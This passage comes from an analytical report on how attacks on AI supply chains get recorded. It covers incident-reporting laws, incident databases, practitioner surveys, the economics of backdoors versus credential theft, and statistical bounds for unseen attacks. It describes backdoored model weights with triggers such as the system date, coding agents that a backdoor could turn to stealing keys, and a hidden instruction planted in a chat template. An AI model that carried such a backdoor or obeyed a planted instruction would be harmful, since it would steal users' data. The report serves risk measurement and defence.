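The securities rule is the only one in the table that makes individual reports public. A company listed in the United States must decide whether an incident is material and, if it is, describe it in a Form 8-K filing. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* indicates that the requirement was still in force in September 2026. But a large company can replace some stolen keys and conclude that the theft wouldn't matter to investors. It can also report the theft without naming the library, since the rule does not require technical details that would hinder the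 company's response.

None of these four laws defines an incident by whether it involves AI, so even someone with access to every report could have trouble picking out the AI cases.

### AI laws and the backdoored model

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit assessment, so a system that assessed the creditworthiness of the bank's customers would be high-risk, but the bank's customer chatbot probably is not.

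The duty's start date is less clear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the sections that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. So the reporting duty formally applies before the classification that decides who owes it. Providers probably won't have much to report before December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

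The definition of a serious incident is a bigger obstacle. To qualify, an AI system's failure must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The poisoned library might qualify if the theft exposed personal data and the company could connect the exposure to a failure of its high-risk system. The backdoored model wouldn't qualify, because nobody knows of any harm.

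The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reports should give authorities an early warning of dangerous patterns. A backdoor found before an attacker uses it would be an ideal early warning, but the provider doesn't have to report it.

The most powerful general-purpose models come under separate rules, which already apply. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific reporting deadlines for developers who sign it.

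The code is voluntary, but it goes further than Article 73 on cybersecurity breaches. Developers have five days to report a serious breach, including theft of a model's weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This rule might apply if an intruder altered a leading model's weights inside the developer's systems, even before any user was harmed. It would rarely cover models from a hub, which are usually much smaller and may come from anonymous accounts.

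Developers who sign must also keep their documentation for at least five years. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents. This may help a developer notice a problem with its own model, but these sources mostly cover events that are already public.

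California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, a level that only a few companies reach. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as a critical safety incident only if they result in death or bodily injury. If an attacker put a backdoor into a leading model and the developer removed it before it hurt anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report it under this provision. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but a researcher who reported the backdoor would be reporting something that doesn't meet the legal definition.

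New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither state's law covers the poisoned library unless the theft leads to much worse consequences.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering the backdoored model, because it counts incidents that could affect a product's security as well as those that have. If a company sold an assistant built on the model and learned that the trigger made it reveal customers' data, the company would have a strong reason to report the backdoor, although regulators may have to decide whether a backdoor in the weights is a severe incident. If a hobbyist published the model for free, there might be no manufacturer to report it. As of December 2026, none of the eight rules clearly requires the researcher who found the backdoor or the hub that removed the model to tell an authority.

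### What the incident databases accept

Incident databases can include events that no law requires anyone to report, but they depend on somebody having already written about them. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects news articles and other public accounts of harm or near harm involving an AI system. Anyone can submit an account, and editors decide whether to accept it. They group reports of the same event under one number, so ten articles about one attack shouldn't be counted as ten attacks.

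An incident database could include the backdoored model as a near harm if the researcher published the finding. The poisoned library is a less obvious fit. It harms people who build AI systems without necessarily making any AI system malfunction, so an editor could reasonably treat it as an ordinary software attack.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that relies much more on automation. Software collects news stories, and AI writes the summaries and the explanations of why each event counts as an incident. The monitor also has a category for hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. The backdoored model would fit that category, but the monitor would include it only if the press covered it.

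The OECD's entries on LiteLLM show how easily a reader could misunderstand such a database. *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) is dated 24 March, the day of the attack. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* is dated 11 August 2026, and a reader who found only that entry might conclude that the OECD took 140 days to record the attack. The March entry removes the evidence for a long delay, but it doesn't prove that the OECD recorded the attack within hours, because its date may be that of the first news story rather than of the entry itself.

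At least one more entry comes from the same campaign: OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), dated 31 March, which covers the breach at Mercor. Its explanation starts by referring to "both incidents", which suggests that the software had combined stories about two events. Counting entries would give three attacks from one compromise of LiteLLM, while counting exposed organisations would give a total of about 2,500. Either number could be useful, but a rise in entries might only mean that journalists kept writing about the same attack.

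The August entry also lists 434,000 software pipelines as affected. That figure is almost certainly a misreading of the number of stolen files in the archive, since many files could come from the same pipeline. The August entry describes LiteLLM as an AI system, while the March entry describes it as an AI-related software package. Under the AI Act's definition, a program that only forwards requests to other companies' models might not be an AI system. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's monitor, which would make the two easier to compare if both also classified such programs the same way.

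MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK. Researchers and companies can submit case studies, and MITRE decides which to publish. The published cases include real attacks, such as torchtriton, and demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT. In PoisonGPT, the security company Mithril Security edited a model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon and uploaded it to Hugging Face to show it could be done. Demonstrations belong in a catalogue of techniques, but because ATLAS includes them, the number of case studies can't be used as a count of incidents.

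In 2024 MITRE also started a scheme for sharing AI incidents confidentially. A company submits an account, MITRE removes identifying details, and participating organisations can learn from it. The company with the backdoored model could use the scheme without announcing its mistake to customers. The scheme may hold cases that the public databases lack, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how many attacks have occurred.

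### Why a tampered model fits poorly in the CVE list

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that different organisations know they are discussing the same one. Researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker or to another organisation authorised to assign numbers. Each entry describes the flaw and lists which versions have it. Users can then check whether they have an affected version and install a corrected one.

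A flaw can get a CVE number without a known victim, as mcp-remote's did. Tampering can also qualify, as it did for XZ Utils, where two identifiable versions of a legitimate product contained malicious code. The Open Source Security Foundation keeps a separate list of packages that are malicious from the start. The poisoned library would therefore fit in one of these two catalogs, but a reader would need another source to learn whether anyone lost credentials.

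Neither list has a clear place for a backdoored model. Models on a hub often lack the numbered releases that ordinary software has, and other users may have retrained, compressed or merged the model under new names. Each of these copies may still contain the backdoor, but a search for the original file's digital fingerprint would miss them all.

A backdoor in a model's weights is also harder to fix than a flaw in a program. A program's maker can correct the code and release a new version, but a developer may be unable to remove a backdoor from weights without retraining the model, and an anonymous uploader who planted the backdoor has no wish to fix it. If the tester doesn't know the trigger, it is hard even to show other people that the backdoor exists. A database entry could still help people avoid a named file, but users would learn little from it about the copies they run.

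### Evidence that companies withhold cyberattacks

Companies have a financial reason to keep attacks secret. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. They measured how each company's share value changed in the month the news came out.

Share prices fell about 3.6% on average after an outsider revealed an attack that the company had withheld, and about 0.7% after a company disclosed one voluntarily. Amir, Levi and Livne take this as evidence that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones.

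Withheld attacks may look more severe than disclosed ones for other reasons. Investors may punish a company for hiding an attack as well as for the damage. Outsiders may also be more likely to discover large attacks, so the sample would be missing the small ones that companies hid. Withheld attacks could then look more severe even if managers chose what to withhold at random. The study shows that some companies withheld attacks, but it can't measure how many were never discovered.

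The researchers also estimated from the share prices that managers choose to disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of one. This figure describes investors' suspicion, but it is easy to misquote as the share of all attacks that companies disclose, which the study did not measure.

A simplified example shows why suspicion matters. Suppose an attack would reduce a company's value by 5% if everyone knew about it. If investors think an attack is 40% likely, the share price has already fallen by

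0.4 × 5% = 2%

and an announcement costs another 3%. If they think it is only 10% likely, the price has fallen by 0.5%, so an announcement costs 4.5%. The less anyone suspects, the more a manager has to lose by speaking. The figures of 5% and 10% are invented, and the calculation leaves out fines, lawsuits and any penalty for hiding the attack.

If the same reasoning holds for AI, companies would be especially reluctant to disclose a tampered model, because few investors would suspect one. The study doesn't test this, since it concerns cyberattacks in general. It also came out five years before the current American securities rule, which requires companies to disclose material incidents. A company still decides whether an incident is material, so the incentive to stay silent hasn't disappeared.

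### Confidential or public reporting

Confidential reporting removes some of these drawbacks. A company is more likely to admit that it left a key in a public repository if its customers and competitors won't read about it. Confidentiality also matters while an attack is under way. If a company publicly describes a weakness before fixing it, other attackers can exploit it, and the original intruder learns of the discovery and can delete the evidence.

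According to LexBlog, five American banking associations petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May 2025 to drop its rule on public disclosure of cyberattacks, saying that it conflicts with confidential reporting requirements. The banks would also benefit from less bad publicity, but the conflict could still be real. Criminals can exploit such a rule too. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company, had failed to disclose an attack that AlphV itself had carried out.

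The SEC had not dropped the rule by September 2026, though it has moved away from other reporting requirements. CyberScoop reported that the agency withdrew proposals that would have required investment companies and advisers to report significant incidents to it and publicly disclose past ones.

A promise of confidentiality is only useful if companies trust it to last. A 2015 American law protects companies from some legal consequences when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains that the law expired on 1 October 2025 and that Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until 30 January 2026. During the lapse, lawyers might reasonably have advised companies not to share such information.

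The two kinds of incident already described provide the best argument for publication. In the LiteLLM attack, nobody had a list of everyone who had installed the infected versions, so a private notice could not have reached them all. A public warning let users check their own machines. OpenAI's public admission prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and a private report to a regulator might not have had that effect.

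Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. FutureSearch's public log helped show that LiteLLM's estimate of 40 minutes was too short. If the report had been confidential, the regulator might have had only the company's figure.

The difference could also be large for anyone trying to estimate how common attacks are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the 2,488 organisations in Hudson Rock's list had reported their exposure confidentially. Authorities would have about 249 reports, compared with five public confirmations. The recording probability, q, would not change, because it concerns only the public record.

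The two approaches can work together if companies report in confidence and the authority publishes what it learns without naming them. American aviation has done this since 1976. Pilots and other staff report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. Staff have a reason to report because doing so gives them some protection from penalties for unintentional violations.

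This would suit the backdoored model well. The public needs the name and fingerprint of the dangerous file quickly, but it doesn't need to know which company used it. A warning about the poisoned library is even more urgent, since every hour gives the thieves more time to use the stolen keys. The victims' names can come later, or stay private unless their own customers are at risk.

Counting attacks requires even less detail. An authority could publish how many reports it received, what kind of component the attackers altered and how long each attack went unnoticed. California will start publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027. But its law usually requires developers to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a summary that lists no tampered models would be very weak evidence that developers had found none.

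## The argument that attacks on models are rare

Sceptics can make a good case that the public record contains few attacks on models because few people attack them. Practitioners rarely describe such attacks even in anonymous surveys, outsiders often can't reach the data or models they would need to alter, and criminals have easier ways to make money. If the sceptics are right, the number of recorded attacks would stay close to zero even if the recording probability, q, were high.

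### What practitioners report in surveys

Surveys can uncover incidents that never appear in the press, because an engineer can mention an attack in an anonymous questionnaire even if the company would hide it from investors.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. They asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers named poisoning, four named a backdoored model, and none named an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. These answers show what the organisations feared, but the paper does not report what share of them had been attacked. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

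The same paper mentions attacks on Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla, but three of the four references it gives for them are to researchers' experiments. The fourth is to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended in 2016 after users taught it to post offensive messages.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system, product or workflow. They recruited respondents first through their own contacts and then mainly by direct message in online machine learning communities. Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions show that few meant an attack on a model.

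| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion, which means misleading a finished model with a crafted input | 3 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as cryptocurrency mining | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Attacks on machine learning therefore account for 3.6% of the sample, and poisoning for 1.4%. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

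One of the two poisoning reports was vague, but the other shows what an anonymous survey can uncover. The respondent said that employees at a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. If the respondent was right about the sabotage, someone at a supplier deliberately damaged a customer's models through the training data.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that machine-learning incidents are less common than other security incidents. That is plausible, but their survey asked only about AI systems, so it provides no rate of other incidents for comparison. The sample could also make machine-learning incidents seem either rarer or more common than they are. As many as 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, who would have had fewer incidents to report. But one of the communities surveyed was for users of a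 toolkit for testing attacks on models, who may be unusually likely to notice an attack.

### What developers discuss in public

Public discussions among developers show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Nguyen, Le and Babar followed links from Hugging Face model pages to related GitHub projects and collected 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. Their paper, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), has the same title as the Oxford white paper but is a separate work. They trained a language model on hand-labelled examples, and it identified nearly all of the 312,868 discussions they count as security-related. They then read a sample of 753 and labelled the problems in each, often more than one.

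| Where the problem lay | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% |
| External tools and services | 339 | 22% |
| Model | 164 | 11% |
| Data | 77 | 5% |

The figure of 312,868 counts discussions that a classifier selected as being about security issues, which the researchers define to include accidents as well as attacks. The most common problem was incompatible software or files, which can make a program crash. While drawing their sample, the researchers found that about 13% of the selected discussions weren't about security.

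Many of the model and data problems were not attacks either. They included models that write insecure code, models that never stop generating text, and leaks of private data. In one case, a model added unwanted web links to its answers after someone retrained it on badly cleaned data. A poisoned model might behave the same way, but Nguyen and colleagues treat this case as a data quality problem.

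This partly supports the sceptics, since developers seem to spend far more time on ordinary software problems than on tampered models. But developers can only discuss problems they notice. A developer who treats a model as a black box may assume that odd behaviour comes from a bad model and never raise it as a security problem. Developers also had little to suggest when the problem was in a model or its data. The sample contained 658 labels for solutions involving software and external tools, and 39 for solutions involving models and data.

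### How much access attackers have

Attacks on models may also be rare because outsiders can't access them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what people outside the company could see or change. They recruited the practitioners through personal contacts, social media and online communities.

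Most respondents (71.6%) said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs. An attacker who poisons a company's own data needs access to the training data to plant the backdoor and to the inputs to trigger it. Researchers often assume that attackers have much more access than these respondents reported. Of 32 academic papers on backdoors that Grosse and colleagues considered, 20 involved altering 10–30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why surveys find so few incidents.

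But a supply-chain attacker doesn't need direct access to the victim's systems. Among respondents who said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it beforehand. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models that came from someone else, and the supplier could have put a backdoor in the model without seeing the customer's data. Later research found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough, however large the training set, so it matters less that attackers can rarely alter 10% of the data. Limited access is therefore a good reason to expect few direct attacks on a company's models, but a much weaker reason to expect few attacks through its suppliers.

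These surveys also predate most of the events in the current record, and they describe a different technology. Grosse and colleagues did not survey people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. About 53% of their respondents used data with between 10 and 1,000 features, or input values, per example. That is typical of a model that scores loan applications from a table of figures, but not of a chatbot like the bank's.

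### Why theft usually pays better

People often sum up the economic argument for scepticism with a phrase from Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient shows which small changes to an input would change a model's answer most, and researchers use it to craft inputs that make the model give wrong answers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people from industry and could not identify a real attacker who used gradients this way.

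*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders in network traffic. It argues that real attackers can't see such a system's gradients and would do better with simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence that attackers who use gradients don't exist. Both papers concern attempts to deceive a finished model rather than tampering with one before it reaches the user, but the broader idea still applies to backdoors, because an attacker has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works.

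The cost of making a backdoor is not the main obstacle, since it can be under $100. The attacker must also get the model to a victim and then profit from it. Suppose the keys stolen from one organisation are worth $20,000, a malicious package has a 50% chance of getting them, and the attack costs $1,000. The expected profit is

0.5 × $20,000 − $1,000 = $9,000

Now suppose the attacker makes a backdoored model for $100 instead. There is a 1% chance that the organisation adopts it, a 50% chance that the backdoor survives further training, and a 10% chance that the attacker can get the trigger to the model. The chance that all three happen is

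0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. For the backdoor to be as profitable as the theft, a success would have to be worth

($9,000 + $100) / 0.0005 = $18.2 million

These numbers are invented, but they show how a backdoor can be cheap to make and still a bad investment for a thief. Stealing secrets also pays sooner. After the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, criminals used some of the stolen secrets within 24 hours, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor might wait months for a victim to adopt the model.

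The recorded cases fit this argument well. The fake torchtriton package took keys, the first infected Ultralytics release mined cryptocurrency, and both LiteLLM attacks stole credentials. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) also observes that real supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks have compromised the computer rather than the model.

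Mir2k, the account behind two of the malicious models on Hugging Face, is probably the best example for the sceptics. Whoever ran it could have changed any of the weights but attached a password-stealing program instead. The intruders at Mercor also seem to have stolen data without poisoning any.

The record of attacks would look much the same if backdoors were common and nobody found them. Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary supply-chain attacks tend to cause suspicious network traffic or requests to the operating system, which security tools can detect. The scan that found Mir2k's models could not have found a backdoor in the weights. The recorded cases therefore show that many attackers prefer theft, but they don't show that other attacks are rare.

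### Attacks that respondents could not have noticed

The surveys have the same weakness, because respondents can't report an attack they didn't detect. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on machine-learning systems. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect such systems.

In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers could have helped in calculating q, which depends partly on that likelihood. But they were spread evenly around 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers decided that the answers contained too little information to use. The practitioners may have been guessing.

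An anonymous survey can pick up attacks that companies have kept quiet about, but not attacks they haven't noticed. It is good evidence about attacks that victims usually notice, such as cryptocurrency mining. Even specialists struggle to find backdoors in weights, so we would expect few reports of them whether the attacks are rare or common.

### False answers in surveys of rare events

Surveys can also make rare attacks look common. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley, of Microsoft Research, explain that some respondents will always exaggerate, lie or make mistakes. If they outnumber the real victims, the survey mostly measures their false answers.

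Let r be the true share of organisations that have suffered an attack, s the share of victims who correctly answer yes, and f the share of other organisations that wrongly answer yes. Then

share who answer yes = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 organisations whether they have used a backdoored model. Only one has, and it correctly answers yes. If 1% of the other 999 answer yes by mistake, they add about ten false reports to the one true report. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, 11 times the real rate of 0.1%.

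Suppose one in 1,000 organisations has suffered an attack on a model and reports it, while 1% of the others report one by mistake. A survey of 100,000 organisations would then collect 100 true reports and about 999 false ones. A larger survey doesn't help, because true and false reports grow in proportion. The same error rate hardly matters for a common problem. If 300 of 1,000 organisations had suffered ordinary malware infections, mistaken reports from 1% of the others would add only seven.

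Victims may also be more willing to respond. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, half of all victims answer a survey, but only a tenth of non-victims do. If 1% of organisations were victims, they would make up almost 5% of the responses.

Estimates of financial losses are even less reliable, because one respondent's report of an enormous loss can't be offset by negative answers from others. In a 2006 American survey of identity theft with about 5,000 respondents, the researchers discarded two doubtful answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total, tripling it.

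The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues shows that respondents can misunderstand attacks on AI. One respondent described something like poisoning, then explained that a badly configured filter had caused it. The researchers also asked about an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some said they were very concerned about it. People who take an imaginary attack seriously may also misidentify a real one, although being concerned about an attack is different from claiming to have suffered one.

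This is a reason to be careful with surveys by companies that sell AI security products. A vendor with the same 139 responses could truthfully announce that 17% of practitioners had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only the answers to the follow-up question show that the share describing an attack on machine learning was about a fifth of that. A survey that asks about "AI breaches" without such a question might count a stolen LiteLLM key, a leaked chat log and a poisoned model as the same thing.

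We can infer very little about the true rate of poisoning from two reports among 139 respondents, because respondents may report attacks that did not happen or miss ones that did. The true share of respondents affected could be zero if both reports were mistaken, or about 14% if both were right but only one victim in ten notices an attack. Having only two cases adds further uncertainty, which these figures leave out.

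### Attackers with other motives

The economic argument applies to attackers who want money, but some want something else. The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years preparing, the SolarWinds attackers spent about 13 months, and the Pravda network publishes millions of articles that hardly anyone visits. None of these efforts would make sense as a way to earn money quickly.

In the invented example, a backdoor had to be worth $18.2 million to match an ordinary theft. An intelligence service might value influence over a foreign ministry's AI system at more than that. It could also accept a plan that would probably fail, since it doesn't need each attack to make a profit.

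Spies also have easier options than attacking a model. The SolarWinds attackers were patient and skilled, yet they used ordinary malicious code because it gave them access to their victims' networks. A backdoored model would have been a strange choice for copying files. It makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change what a system does over a long period, such as how it describes a war or which loans it approves. The economic argument is weakest for these attackers, and the surveys are unlikely to detect them because such attackers would try hardest to avoid notice.

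People inside a company or its suppliers are another exception. The employees who may have sabotaged the labelling wanted to protect their jobs, and they already had access to the data. Gao and colleagues also mention a 2024 incident caused by an insider at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

### How coding agents change the calculation

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf, could also make backdoors more attractive to thieves. With a backdoored model that approves loans, the attacker has to submit an application containing the trigger and then profit from the wrong decision. A coding agent often has access to the victim's files and keys, so a backdoor could make the agent steal them directly. The trigger could also be something that occurs in normal work, such as the year in the system date, so the attacker wouldn't have to send it.

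In the example, this would raise the chance that the trigger reaches the model from 10% to nearly 100%. The required value of a success would then fall to

$9,100 / (0.01 × 0.5 × 1) = $1.82 million

If the attacker could also raise the chance of adoption from 1% to 10%, perhaps by tampering with a popular model instead of uploading an unknown one, the figure would fall to $182,000. That is a hundredth of the original, but about nine times the $20,000 that the stolen keys were worth, so on these assumptions a thief would still choose the malicious package. However, the attacker would have to make the backdoor only once, and one popular model could carry it to many organisations.

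At least one attacker has tried to exploit agents through a model file. The timdedid models carried a hidden instruction in the chat template, which is much easier to edit than the weights and can have the same effect on an agent that obeys the instruction. As long as malicious templates work, attackers have little reason to train a backdoor. If Hugging Face and other hubs begin to block these templates reliably, attackers will have more reason to use the weights.

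## How to estimate and act on a risk with few recorded incidents

The cases so far differ in what the attackers tampered with, who found out and how much evidence survived. The last column of the table uses the steps that make up the recording probability, q. An attack is recorded only if it leaves a trace and people then notice it, recognise it as tampering, make it public and classify it as AI-related.

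| Case | Layer | Who found it | Delay | Where evidence was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | build pipeline (not AI) | FireEye, a customer | 296 days | Recognition: an earlier investigation may have missed it |
| PyTorch, 2022 | software package | not public | about 5 days | Trace: the exact malicious file is now uncertain |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | software package (not AI) | a programmer looking into slow logins | about 5 weeks | Almost at noticing: the main clue was a half-second delay |
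| Ultralytics, 2024 | build pipeline | a user who compared the package with its source | under 9 hours | Filing: a headline called it an attack on a model |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | software package | a user whose laptop froze | 1 hour 19 minutes | Publication: few exposed organisations have come forward |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | build pipeline | unclear | 11 days from break-in to malicious release | Trace: the attacker deleted workflow records |
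| Fake OpenAI model, 2026 | model repository | HiddenLayer | about a day | Trace: inflated downloads hide the number of victims |
| Mir2k and timdedid, 2026 | model files | Düzgün's scan | under two weeks | Trace: the script that timdedid's models fetched is gone |
| Backdoored weights | weights | nobody so far | unknown | Noticing: ordinary tests don't contain the trigger |
| DeepSeek-R1 | weights | CrowdStrike | unknown | Recognition: no proof of intent |
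| Pravda network | training data and web search | Viginum, NewsGuard and others | unknown | Recognition: no proof that it altered a model |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | packages and outside systems | Anthropic's search of its logs | at least 85 days | Noticing: the victims it reached had detected nothing |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | model hub | Hugging Face's alerts | 5 days at most | Recognition: OpenAI's staff misread earlier signs |

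Some of these delays are approximate. If Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November, Düzgün's scan found them within four days. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* (2026), a summary of a Japanese news report, gives the dates as 14 and 16 November, which would make the delay 10 to 12 days. Accounts also disagree about when the attack began. HeadTopics reports that the first uploads already contained the malware, while 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article on the Hong Kong site HK01, describes them as clean.

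Still, q is probably much higher for packages than for weights. People usually recognised the attacks on packages within hours or days, and most of the missing evidence about them concerns the victims. An attack on weights can go unrecorded altogether, because nobody notices the backdoor or nobody can show that someone planted it.

This makes a single total misleading. Suppose q is 0.5 for packages and 0.02 for weights. Both values are invented, and the examples below also use them. An analyst who knows only the total might divide it by the average of the two values, 0.26. If attackers had carried out 100 attacks on packages and none on weights, the record would include about 50 attacks and the analyst would estimate 192. If all 100 attacks had been on weights, the record would include about two and the analyst would estimate eight.

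Each layer therefore needs its own count and its own q. The risk is hardest to estimate for a layer with no recorded incidents, which seems to be the case for malicious backdoors in weights.

### What an empty record can exclude

Doctors face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if nothing has gone wrong in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out a risk of death much above 3%, but not a risk of 1% or 2%.

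The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when the occurrences are independent of each other. If a period produces μ attacks on average, the chance of exactly k attacks is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

and the chance of none is

P(0) = e^(−μ)

To find the upper bound, we look for the average at which a period without attacks would happen only 5% of the time:

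e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ = ln 20 ≈ 3

This bound assumes that every attack enters the record. If each attack has only a chance q of doing so, the number of recorded attacks still follows a Poisson distribution, but its average is qμ. Setting the chance of an empty record to 5% again gives

e^(−qμ) = 0.05, so μ ≈ 3/q

With no recorded attacks, the 95% upper bound is 6 attacks at q = 0.5 and 150 at q = 0.02.

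The limit of 3/q applies to the average number of attacks that the conditions of the period would produce. The limit on the number that actually happened is similar. If N attacks happened, the chance that none was recorded is (1 − q)^N, which falls below 5% at five attacks if q is 0.5 and at 149 if q is 0.02.

One confirmed backdoor would raise the upper bound from 3/q to about 4.7/q, or from 150 to 237 at the lower value of q. It would also rule out zero attacks, which is a bigger change than the rise in the upper bound.

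*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding several bounds together can also make the result too pessimistic. If three package registries have empty records and a q of 0.5 each, adding their bounds gives 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 attacks. But the three records together form one empty record with the same q, so the bound on their total is still 6.

### From a bound to a probability

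The rule of three shows which averages would make an empty record surprising, but not how likely each average is. To estimate that, we need Bayes' rule, which combines the record with a prior, the probability someone gave each average before looking at the record.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that attackers planted no backdoors in a period and that they planted five. If there were none, the record is certain to be empty, leaving aside false reports. If there were five, it is empty with probability (1 − q)^5. After seeing an empty record, the probability of five attacks is

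(1 − q)^5 / [(1 − q)^5 + 1]

At q = 0.5 this is 0.031 / 1.031, or 3%, so the empty record nearly settles the question. At q = 0.02 it is 0.904 / 1.904, or 47%, so the empty record hardly changes the odds.

The sceptics' argument that theft pays better than backdoors belongs in the prior. A sceptic who starts with a 10% chance of five attacks would end with about 0.3% at q = 0.5 and 9% at q = 0.02. At q = 0.02, the sceptic and the person who started with even odds still disagree almost as much as before, so they would do better to discuss attackers' motives than the number of recorded cases.

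In practice nobody knows q either. If 0.5 and 0.02 are equally likely, the chance that five attacks leave no record is the average of 3% and 90%, or about 47%. Starting from even odds, the probability of five attacks is 32%. Averaging the two values of q first would wrongly give a probability of only 18%, because using q = 0.26 leaves out the possibility that q is very low.

Neutral priors, which are meant not to favour any rate of attacks, can give different estimates from the same empty record. With a flat prior, which treats all average numbers of attacks as equally likely, the expected number of attacks is 1/q, or 50 at q = 0.02. With the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to low rates, it is 25. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using whatever real information is available instead, and calls it "better to be candid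 than conservative". For AI attacks, that information would include the surveys, the costs of an attack and the cases in the table.

### Why a low q doesn't prove a high rate

The expected number of recorded attacks is the total number of attacks multiplied by q, the chance that an attack is recorded, so a count alone can't separate the two. Two recorded cases fit four attacks at q = 0.5 and 100 attacks at q = 0.02 equally well. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the same difficulty in public health, where a low count of injuries might mean few injuries or many unreported ones.

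*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) shows why estimating unreported cases requires outside information. If a model treats every reporting probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely and uses a standard neutral prior for the rate, the expected number of assaults is infinite, because reporting probabilities very close to zero allow enormous numbers of unreported cases. The paper therefore uses existing evidence on both incidence and reporting.

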